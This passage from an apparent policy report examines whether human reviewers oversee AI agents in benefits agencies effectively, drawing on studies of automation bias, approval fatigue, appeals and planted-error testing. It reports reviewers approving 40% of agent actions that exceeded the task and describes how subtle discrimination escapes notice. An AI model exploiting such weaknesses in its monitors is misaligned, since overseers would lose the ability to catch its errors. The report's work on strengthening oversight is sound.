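*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, divides the work in a similar way. In its example of software that evaluates job interviews, one goal is to judge whether the software suits an individual applicant, and a separate goal is to check how it performs across groups. The table applies that division to benefit claims.

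| What to check | Expert reading a file | Statistical audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen hardship | Main check, especially if the applicant can explain | Misses it unless somebody recorded it |
| Proportion | Judges the effect on this person | Shows how often the agent proposes the harshest option |
| Lawful discretion | Checks the reasons in the file | Shows whether similar cases get different results |
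| Equal treatment of groups | Finds only blatant cases | Main check |
| Reviewers' own bias | Rarely notices it | Compares overrides across groups and reviewers |

### Whether overseers stop discrimination

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether fair-minded professionals would resist a biased recommendation, as an agency might hope. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the design in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

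About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly, and Germans less so. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often, but even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They also rated the two models as equally fair, according to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

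The generic model still made them less likely to pick Italians. Its effect on gender bias is less certain. Professionals without a model favoured women. The shorter paper concludes that the generic model turned this into a bias against women, but one passage of the full report describes only a smaller bias against men. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared.

The fair model did not remove the professionals' other preferences. They tended to favour applicants from their own country, and German professionals remained biased against Italians even when the model ignored nationality. People who said they relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it, so an agency can't measure its reviewers' independence by asking them.

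In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. Their deference is a serious problem for ethical oversight because a reviewer may recognise an unfair pattern but let it through, taking it for company policy. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations need a system that addresses both human and AI bias, and can't rely on individual overseers.

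The experiment tested decision-support scores in private-sector tasks, so the effect sizes may not apply to a benefits agent. The participants' failure to resist the biased model probably does apply. The generic model's screen openly marked applicants down for being female or Italian. An agent that discriminates would rarely do so as openly, so a caseworker reading its drafts would be less likely to notice.

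Later evidence is mixed. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview, with advice from a simulated AI. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. People's choices mirrored the AI's bias.

Recruiters did better in real work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruiting jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, software recommended candidates, and the recruiter could look at the list or skip it before searching by hand. A woman's chance of selection was 0.70 times a man's among the software's top choices, 0.81 times among the choices of recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.85 times among those of recruiters who looked at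 it and then searched for more people.

Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the kinds of jobs involved. The ratio also compares all the available CVs, regardless of which jobs people were qualified for. Still, the recruiters clearly contacted a more balanced group than the software would have. They could look for candidates it had missed, which a caseworker who can only approve or reject a draft cannot do.

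The Danish figures also show why fairness needs an audit. Recruiters contacted about 23 people per job, too few to reveal a ratio of 0.85. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters and stopped asking new jobseekers for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. Hiding gender had not made the software neutral, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned from the period when recruiters could still see names and photos.

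Reviewers' biases can make a decision less fair than the system's advice. Dyevre reports that Black people receive longer sentences when judges depart from algorithmic recommendations, which suggests that some judges may depart because of bias against a group other than their own. Reviewers can also make decisions fairer, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did when they narrowed a racial gap. An agency therefore has to audit the final decisions as well as the agent's drafts.

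### Showing reviewers the bias

An audit might help the reviewer directly if she could see its result while deciding. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 48 Americans who had no special expertise, in equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The participants granted or denied parole to people in a set of profiles. The researchers had rebalanced real criminal records so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending.

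Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from a simulated AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The order varied. The recommendations were right only half the time, and the researchers generated the charts' figures at random, so neither the recommendations nor the charts could help anyone judge a case.

Daish and colleagues measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people worked alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with both recommendations and the charts. The gap between male and female candidates shrank similarly. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, although the 45% is based on only a few refusals per person. People found the version with charts harder to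 use.

The racial result is much weaker than it looks, because people made more decisions in each successive condition. Someone who makes 8 decisions judges 4 Black and 4 white candidates, so one mistake changes their accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average accuracy gap between the groups of about 28 points after 8 decisions, 20 after 16 and 14 after 32. The observed gaps of 27, 17 and 11 are close to those figures. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study ruled out a significant effect from the number of decisions, but this calculation suggests that chance could explain the whole pattern.

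The idea is still worth testing with equal numbers of decisions and real experts. For an agent, the chart would need figures from past cases. A caseworker could learn, for example, that the agent wrongly refuses three times as many claims from second-language writers, and then read their letters more carefully. She might also overcorrect, so the agency would have to check her decisions too.

### Who takes the blame

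When supervision fails, blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator instead protects the automated system by taking the blame for its failure, despite having little control over the system.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Part of the core melted after operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

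After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone and bore some blame, but Elish's concept draws attention to everyone else who contributed, including whoever designed the job of watching a machine that seldom needed help.

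A caseworker could easily end up in the same position. If she has five minutes for each draft and signs a wrongful refusal, the file will carry her name, but not those of the manager who set the pace, the staff who wrote the agent's instructions or the supplier that trained the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can shift liability onto users and contractors. It also lists a lack of whistle-blower protection as a feature of past disasters, and safety reviews without a veto as a similar weakness in AI development.

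People seem to feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, an AI offered them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. They could also reject everything, but hardly anyone did. After a crash, people who had only one action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

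The participants were not experts, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. But Faas and colleagues connect their result to two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility, which are that a person contributed to the outcome and understood enough about the situation. A caseworker who cannot see the agent's sources, or has no time to open them, fails the second condition even if her signature meets the first. Participants who had only one action available made the best decisions, so an agency may sometimes get safer results by restricting the reviewer, but it then has less reason to hold her responsible.

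### Responsibility before the final review

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (March 2026), management professor Michael Santoro argues that reviewing an agent's output cannot provide public accountability. He writes that the reviewer comes in only after other people have chosen the agent's objectives, its data and the trade-offs it may make. He uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible result when the real authority lies in those earlier choices.

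His main example is a hypothetical platform that manages a city's traffic, electricity, sanitation and policing. The city lets it set intermediate goals. It sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, the extra police record more incidents, and the new records appear to confirm the original prediction. Investment also shifts toward neighbourhoods that already perform well. An official could review every decision and find no error, because the harm comes from how the system balances its goals.

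Santoro wants governments to specify, before deployment, what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it must pass a decision to a person and what should trigger a shutdown. He also separates administrative mistakes, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as never deciding how much efficiency to give up for equal treatment. Elected officials would have to make and defend the political choices.

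The argument is convincing about general rules, because no caseworker could have fixed Ofqual's formula by reviewing individual grades. The evidence is weaker. Santoro's central example is hypothetical, and call workers often declined to follow Allegheny's child-welfare score, which he also cites. The limits he proposes include referral to a person, so he leaves a place for human review, but he rejects the idea that this person can answer for everything.

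*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and would place all responsibility on the people who configure the agent. It also proposes strict liability, under which a firm could be liable without proof of fault, so a supplier could not blame the agent's autonomy. But it would be odd to excuse a caseworker completely for ignoring the hospital letter if she had it in front of her, enough time to read it and the power to change the decision.

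### An official who can refuse

Limits set in advance cannot cover hardship that nobody foresaw, so a person who faces a harsh decision needs to reach an official who can listen, understand the file and change the result. Naming that official also makes it harder for an agency to blame the system. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a similar condition, called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. Naming an official meets that condition only if the official has real power to refuse.

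Time is the easiest part to calculate. The reviewer who could check 90 ordinary files a week would finish only about 69 if one file in ten needed an extra hour of investigation. If her target were 90, she would miss it by investigating, whatever her formal powers.

As in any handoff, the official needs the original documents as well as the agent's account. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that records made automatically while the agent works should replace the agent's own explanations. The official should also have those records, the instructions the agent followed, and the latest audit results for different groups.

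Officials need protection because refusing is a personal risk. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right. An agency should therefore judge a refusal by what the official could reasonably know at the time. EU law on data protection officers is a useful model, since it bars employers from dismissing or penalising them for doing that job. Officials also need a way to pause a whole group of similar decisions. Colleen Taylor at the Australian welfare agency and Sandra Palmen at the Dutch tax authority each recognised a general problem but could not stop it.

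With these conditions in place, people can be held responsible for what they controlled. The official answers for what she could see and change in the file. Her manager answers for the workload, and the staff who wrote the agent's instructions answer for those instructions. The senior official or minister who authorised the agent answers for its goals and for whether the agency audits it. The supplier answers for defects it should have found or disclosed. The agency should correct the applicant's decision without waiting for the others to settle who was at fault.

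Unions can raise problems that are risky for one official to raise alone. In 2017 Australia's Community and Public Sector Union, which represents staff at the welfare agency, called on the government to suspend Robodebt, criticising the removal of human checks and the loss of experienced staff. The government kept using averaged income to raise debts for more than two years after that, until late 2019. A union has an interest in protecting jobs, so its support for human review is not independent evidence that review works.

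## Does human supervision earn public trust?

Agencies also keep people involved because they expect the public to trust a decision more if a human took part in it. Polls support that expectation, since few people want AI to make the final decision on anything serious. Experimental results are more mixed, and the experiments mostly test how people react to a description of human review, not whether the review catches errors.

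### Three things that surveys call trust

If a pollster asks the warehouse worker whether she trusts her government's use of AI, she may think of the unemployment agency in general, the decision it sent her, or whether she would use its online service again. Her answers about each could easily differ. She may distrust the agency but still apply because no other office pays unemployment benefit. She may also accept a generous decision without caring who made it.

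Willingness to use a service matters most when people can choose not to use it. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan warn in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025) that people who need benefits may not apply if they fear a false accusation of fraud. An agency that surveyed only its current claimants would miss these people.

Being trusted is also different from deserving trust. An agency deserves trust if its decisions are mostly right, it treats similar people alike and it corrects its mistakes. The public can see very little of this. The warehouse worker knows what her own letter says, but not how many other letters were wrong. Surveys measure what people believe, so a bad system can score well until somebody exposes its faults, and a good one can score badly because of a scandal over an earlier system.

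### What people expect of government AI

The best international polling comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which surveyed people in 33 of its members in 2025. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports how many respondents were confident that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes.

| What government agencies would do when using AI | Share of people who are confident |
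|---|---|
| Fit services better to individual needs | 43% |
| Reduce costs | 42% |
| Keep human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Treat people fairly and without bias | 35% |
| Be open about how and where they use AI | 34% |
| Protect personal information | 32% |

About as many people doubt there will be human oversight as expect it, with 36% not confident. About 35% were not confident of any of the six. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or didn't know, and the question was about future uses of AI, so many of these opinions probably don't come from experience.

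People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found the same link in Britain and Japan. But the pattern doesn't hold between countries. Norwegians usually report high trust in their government, yet Norway is among the countries where more than 40% of people have low confidence in government AI. A well-regarded agency therefore can't assume its reputation will carry over to its AI agents.

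Americans are more clearly opposed to leaving AI unsupervised. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. About a quarter would let AI assist with parole decisions. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but the participants were not a random sample.

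Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be changing public trust much. The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in 2026, while the share confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%.

In Britain, concern about AI in welfare has grown, though few people know that agencies use it. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a late-2024 survey of 3,513 people. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. Once the survey described it, 59% were concerned, up from 44% two years earlier. About 65% said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence* describes these as appeals to a human.

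People may react to a real safeguard differently than they predict in a survey. Experiments come closer to measuring the real reaction by giving some people a description that includes a human and others one that doesn't.

### What happens when people hear that a human is involved

In an early online experiment from Japan, published in 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo tested the effect of assuring people that humans are still in the decision loop. According to Pickering and colleagues, the assurance significantly increased people's trust in the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. Aoki varied what people read, so the experiment shows the effect of an assurance, which an agency can give even if its reviewers are ineffective.

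Other early studies mostly agreed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. People considered decisions more legitimate when AI supported a human than when it replaced one, and consistently rejected full automation. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), by Horvath, James and colleagues, studied visas and parking permits in Britain with a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature matters to people by showing them invented options with randomly varied features. Pickering and colleagues cite it as further evidence that people trust AI more when they know humans oversee it.

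A vaguer promise appears to be less effective. The same review describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support. People's existing views on privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better than the information did.

In a larger 2025 experiment in Hungary, Ferenc Orbán and Ádám Stefkovics gave 2,100 people hypothetical decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and investment. RECENS's *31st March, 2025* (2025), a research group's notice of the paper, reports that people trusted decisions with human involvement more in every area except investment. The difference was smaller or absent among people who understood AI well or worried little about privacy. The experiment did not include decisions by a benefits office, and the notice gives no effect sizes.

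Based on these experiments, mentioning a human probably raises trust somewhat among the general public. People whose benefits depend on the decision may react differently.

### Welfare claimants are harder to reassure

Dong and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two, people rated their preference between public servants and an AI program that would decide benefit claims faster but wrongly refuse more of them, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, Americans would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful refusals to get a decision a week sooner, and the British would accept an increase of 5 points.

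In the British experiment, which had 1,462 participants, some of the options made the AI exactly as fast and as accurate as the public servants. People still leaned slightly towards the public servants, with an average answer of 45.4, and differences in speed or accuracy can't explain that preference.

The British experiment also tested a promise of human redress by telling some participants that claimants could ask for a remedy if they felt the AI had unfairly rejected them. These participants believed an appeal was possible, but they were not significantly more willing to let the AI decide. The effect on a standardised scale was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07), so any real effect is probably small. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says instead that a right of appeal slightly increased trust. Either way, the effect is far weaker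 than the 65% in the British poll would suggest.

Claimants were 5.9 points more averse to AI than non-claimants in the first American experiment and 5.7 points more averse in the British one. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. Most respondents in an ordinary national poll don't claim benefits, so a government could get majority support for an agent that most claimants would rather avoid.

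People who disliked an option also expected to trust the government less if it adopted that option. Increases in wrongful refusals correlated more strongly with lost trust (about 0.4) than gains in speed did with added trust (0.2 to 0.25), which is a reason for an agency to put accuracy ahead of speed. But the researchers told participants the error rates. Real applicants usually don't see them, and may have only the agency's description of its safeguards to judge by.

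### Stakes, expertise and outcomes

The effect of human involvement might depend on the stakes. In the survey by Pickering and colleagues, people in Britain and Japan were fairly open to AI for routine tasks and less so for complex or discretionary decisions, but the survey didn't test whether adding a human would help.

In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people renew an identity card and apply for social housing at a kiosk that appeared automated but was operated by a hidden person. Each participant dealt with AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human advised by AI. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only about 14 people in each, the study was likely to miss any effect that wasn't very large. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful, not just symbolic.

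The public doesn't necessarily prefer the reviewers who are best at finding errors. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* reports survey experiments in Norway in which officials used AI as a decision-support tool. Respondents tended to consider technical expertise less important in these officials than in officials who worked without AI. They also sometimes wanted officials who were more like themselves. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey similarly found in a 2023 conjoint experiment, *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, that whether people preferred a human to AI depended on the official.

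An agency that chose reviewers to please the public might get relatable officials who know too little to correct the agent.

Most of these experiments used hypothetical decisions in which nobody lost a benefit, so there is little evidence on whether the outcome affects how much people care about human review. People who were just refused a benefit may care much more about whether a person read their file than people who just received one. To find out, an agency would have to survey real applicants and compare those it approved with those it refused.

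It is also uncertain how far the results apply to agents. Dong's AI program decides claims, as an agent might, but it doesn't write to the applicant or ask her former employer for records. People could well feel differently about a program that did.

### Reassurance without a working check

Suppose two benefits offices both tell applicants, "A caseworker makes the final decision." Caseworkers in the first office catch 60% of the agent's errors, while those in the second catch 5% because they have two minutes for each file. The statement would probably raise applicants' trust by about the same amount in both offices, even though only the first has done much to deserve it.

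In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of an invented medical system called DocBot. A doctor's approval doesn't make DocBot's diagnoses more accurate, but it may make patients trust them more. Patients may assume that the doctor can explain the results even when she can't. This trust can help the system spread. According to In-Mind, there is much stronger evidence that human oversight makes people more willing to accept AI than that it reduces errors.

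The public isn't easily persuaded, which limits false reassurance. Only 37% of people in the OECD survey expected humans to keep the final say, and the promise of redress barely changed the British participants' views. The risk of false reassurance is probably greatest where people know least about the system and can't find out more.

Algorithm registers, public lists in which an authority describes the algorithms it uses, are meant to help with that. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined an unnamed Dutch city's register, which listed 18 systems in use. They focused on Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies legal rules that people have written into software, so it is much simpler than an agent.

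The register entry stresses that Avola doesn't decide anything automatically and that the caseworker has the final say. In workshops, de Troya and colleagues asked staff from the city, municipal ombudsmen and civil society organisations what the entry left out. One participant pointed out that the entry couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, or have to write a justification for colleagues in quality control whenever they disagree with Avola. De Troya and colleagues call the entry's claim a "comforting but shaky reassurance".

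The city had also assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights. The register listed the assessment but not its contents. When de Troya and colleagues obtained it, they found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights. But when asked on the form how the city measured errors, staff wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". De Troya and colleagues suspect that staff lacked the expertise or time to answer more fully, and note that the supplier may test Avola more thoroughly.

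The study shows that a city told the public about a human safeguard without error figures that could support the claim. It doesn't show that Avola's caseworkers miss errors, because the failures it describes are scenarios, such as a caseworker accepting a refusal based on out-of-date records, and only eight people took part. It also didn't measure whether reading the register made anyone more trusting. An agency could easily publish the same claim of a human safeguard for an AI agent. The claim would be even less reliable then, because an agent also gathers the facts on which the caseworker bases her final say.

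An agency that wants to be trusted may also have a reason to say less about the risks of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read about the benefits of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement, sometimes along with one of its risks. Reading about the benefits raised trust in government, but adding a risk, such as that people might not be able to contest a decision fully, lowered it. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people view AI more favourably after thinking about the flaws of human decisions. An agency could therefore improve its ratings by choosing what to mention, without improving its decisions.

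### The value of being heard

People want a human involved for reasons besides accuracy. According to In-Mind, they expect a human to consider their circumstances, explain a decision, be open to persuasion and answer for mistakes. The participants in the kiosk study wanted a conversation before the decision, so they could describe their situation, and another afterwards if they needed to appeal.

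The warehouse worker may feel this strongly. If a caseworker phones her about the gap in her earnings, she can explain that she was in hospital and ask what happens next. Even if the agent would have reached the same decision from the letter, the call gives her a chance to speak and an explanation from someone who will answer her questions. Many people would consider that part of fair treatment by a government. On this view, a study that counts only errors understates the caseworker's value.

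This is a good reason not to remove people as soon as the agent becomes more accurate. But it doesn't justify purely symbolic review, because the benefits depend on what the human does. A caseworker who approves a draft without contacting the applicant hasn't heard her, and one who can't see the agent's reasons can't explain them. If the caseworker can't change the decision, inviting the applicant to persuade the caseworker is misleading. And if a refusal is wrong, a sympathetic phone call does little to help the applicant pay her rent.

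An agency can also listen to people without having a human approve every draft. It could let an agent finish ordinary claims and have caseworkers spend the time they save talking to applicants who ask for it. An office with too few staff may have to choose between approving drafts and talking to applicants.

### Appeals as a second human review

An appeal brings in a person after the decision. Typically, the applicant asks the agency to reconsider, and another official reviews the file. If that fails, the applicant can usually go to an independent tribunal or a judge. The person hearing an appeal has advantages over a caseworker who approves drafts. She knows that somebody disputes the decision, so she has a reason to look for a mistake, and the applicant can add facts that the AI agent never had.

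Appeals can correct many refusals in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, but most refusals are never appealed. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals (about 374,000), and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions they reconsidered (about 306,000). Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million or so refusals.

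The 82% reversal rate isn't an error rate for all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some reversals probably happened because a doctor sent in a missing document. But some of the unchallenged refusals were probably wrong too. If a quarter of them were, about 700,000 wrongful refusals would have stood, more than twice the number reversed on appeal. Insurers made these decisions with various mixtures of staff and software, so the figures are evidence about appeals and not about AI.

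Unemployment claimants may find it harder to appeal than Medicare Advantage patients, whose doctors can file the appeal for them. Doctors know the rules and want the treatment to go ahead. The warehouse worker may have nobody to appeal for her. She has to suspect a mistake, understand the letter, meet the deadline and manage without the money while she waits. If people who write in a second language appeal less often, uncorrected errors will fall more heavily on them.

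Many errors also give the person affected no sign that anything went wrong. An applicant whose weekly payment is $15 too low will probably assume the calculation is right.

In a hypothetical example, an agent decides 10,000 claims a week and makes 200 errors, of which 80 are wrongful refusals, 70 are underpayments and 50 are overpayments. If 12% of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 3% of those underpaid and none of those overpaid, the agency receives about 12 justified appeals. If it upholds 80% of them, it corrects about 9 of the 200 errors. An agency that reported only a dozen appeals from 10,000 claims could make the agent look almost perfect.

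Appeals could also alert an agency to errors that affect many people, if somebody looks for patterns in them. With Robodebt, tribunal rulings against averaging changed only individual cases. The Dutch city with the Avola register may have a milder version of this weakness in its complaints procedure, which is less formal than an appeal. The city passes each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, and its assessment says it doesn't track error metrics. De Troya and colleagues warn that staff may therefore settle complaints one at a time without noticing a common cause. If a rule were coded wrongly, people who complained might get their money while Avola kept giving caseworkers the same wrong answer about everyone else.

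## What makes expert supervision work better, and when should something else replace it?

Appeals correct few of an agent's mistakes, so an agency has to catch most of them earlier. Several changes could help its experts do that, but researchers have tested hardly any of them on experts who supervise agents in government. Measuring how many errors reviewers miss is probably the most useful change, because without that number an agency can't tell whether the others are working. For some tasks, better review won't be enough, and the agency should restrict the agent, check it with software or not use it.

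### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

If an expert reads the documents and records her own decision before opening the agent's draft, the draft cannot anchor that decision. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they make people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

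According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations, at least when people make a single decision. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. With a long benefit file, checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding. Explanations can also do harm. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations made them less accurate.

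Forcing doesn't always work, though. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Judging a person's risk from a file is closer to casework than many laboratory tasks are, so this result should concern a benefits office.

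The main drawback is that a caseworker who decides every claim herself first loses most of the time the agent saved, so the method makes more sense for refusals and referred cases. People also dislike it, and the measures that most reduce over-reliance tend to be the most frustrating. In return, the agency gets a record of what the expert thought before and after she saw the draft, so it can check how often the agent changed her mind.

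A clearer display would be cheaper, but it may not make people's checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work. People missed small but important errors when the screen listed the agent's steps. A new design that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An agency that judged the new screen by staff feedback would probably conclude, wrongly, that it had fixed the problem.

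### Pauses before serious actions

An agent can stop before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a refusal or disclosing a record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a requirement that the agent give a person structured information and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents software offers two kinds of pause. In the first, the person decides whether to approve the action. In the second, she takes back control and can change the details first. Only the second would let a caseworker delete the hospital stay from a letter to the warehouse worker's former employer.

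Pausing an agent at well-chosen points so that someone can check its work can save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut task time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred working this way. Someone who notices early that the agent misread a letter doesn't have to redo the calculation that depends on it.

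Reviewers tire when an agent pauses too often for approval. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to a US government consultation, both named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Microsoft argued for referring only uncertain or higher-impact actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling, without human reviewers, to show that sending more actions to a reviewer who tires can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and 10 are harmful. If the agency pauses the 50 riskiest, which include 8 of the harmful ones, an attentive reviewer might catch 6. If it pauses all 500, she sees all 10 harmful actions but may be so tired that she catches only 3.

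The expert also has to recognise a bad action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study, people who reviewed an agent's actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task, or 40%. They weren't experts working in their own field, so caseworkers might do better.

### Planted errors

X-ray software at US airports adds pictures of guns or explosives to images of real bags, and screeners have to spot them. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report, says that managers must check the results monthly and that screeners who spot less than a target share of the added pictures must take more training. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests a similar "mystery shopping" test, in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is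 meaningful.

Planted errors measure detection, but they also make errors less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. But they also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Planting errors may therefore make caseworkers more willing to override without making them more skilled, so the agency should measure false overrides too. Feedback on the planted errors might improve their skill, since reviewers otherwise seldom learn what they missed.

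A caseworker who reviews 90 drafts a week from an agent that is right 98% of the time will see about two real errors. If the agency planted two more each week, she would see about twice as many, and after a year the agency would have about 100 test results, enough to estimate the share of errors she catches to within about 10 percentage points. After three months the margin would be nearly 20 points, so it would be unfair to discipline anyone based on one quarter's score.

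Planted errors have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport spotted 88% of planted threats on average. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 of these images, they judged about a third to contain visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Some screeners may have learned to recognize the fake images, in which case the 88% overstates how well they detect real threats. Caseworkers could similarly learn to recognize planted drafts if these always involve an odd employer.

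For written work, deleting a fact may test a reviewer better than adding a mistake. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers put 100 errors into ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and found that making good errors required deleting text as well as adding mistakes. An agency could delete a hospital stay from the facts in a draft and see whether the caseworker notices.

The programme also needs upkeep. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013. On some new machines, a software incompatibility had kept the feature switched off for a long time.

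### Rotation, practice and incentives

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, shifts, rotating staff between work with and without the agent, and regular practice deciding cases unaided. These ideas fit what is known about fatigue and lost skill, but the paper takes them from other fields and doesn't test them on people who supervise agents.

Practice takes up reviewing time. Six reviewers who can each handle 90 referrals a week have a combined capacity of 540. If each spends half a day a week practising, that falls to 486, slightly below the 500 referrals in the earlier staffing example. The office can recover some of that time by having caseworkers practise on live claims. A caseworker decides the claim without seeing the agent's draft, and the office then compares the decision with the draft, which also tests the agent.

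People should take breaks on a schedule rather than rely on how alert they feel. *Looks Fine to Me* reports an early study of 12 people in which users could describe times when they had stopped overseeing an agent properly, but might not have noticed at the time.

None of this helps much if managers punish careful review. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or banned staff from overriding jobseekers' profiles because the managers feared scrutiny from above. It also reports that Robodebt's performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend removing such targets and keeping the reviewer's job separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's output passes. Medicare's WISeR trial lacks that separation because the companies that earn money from denied claims also supply the clinicians who check the denials.

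### Widening autonomy in stages

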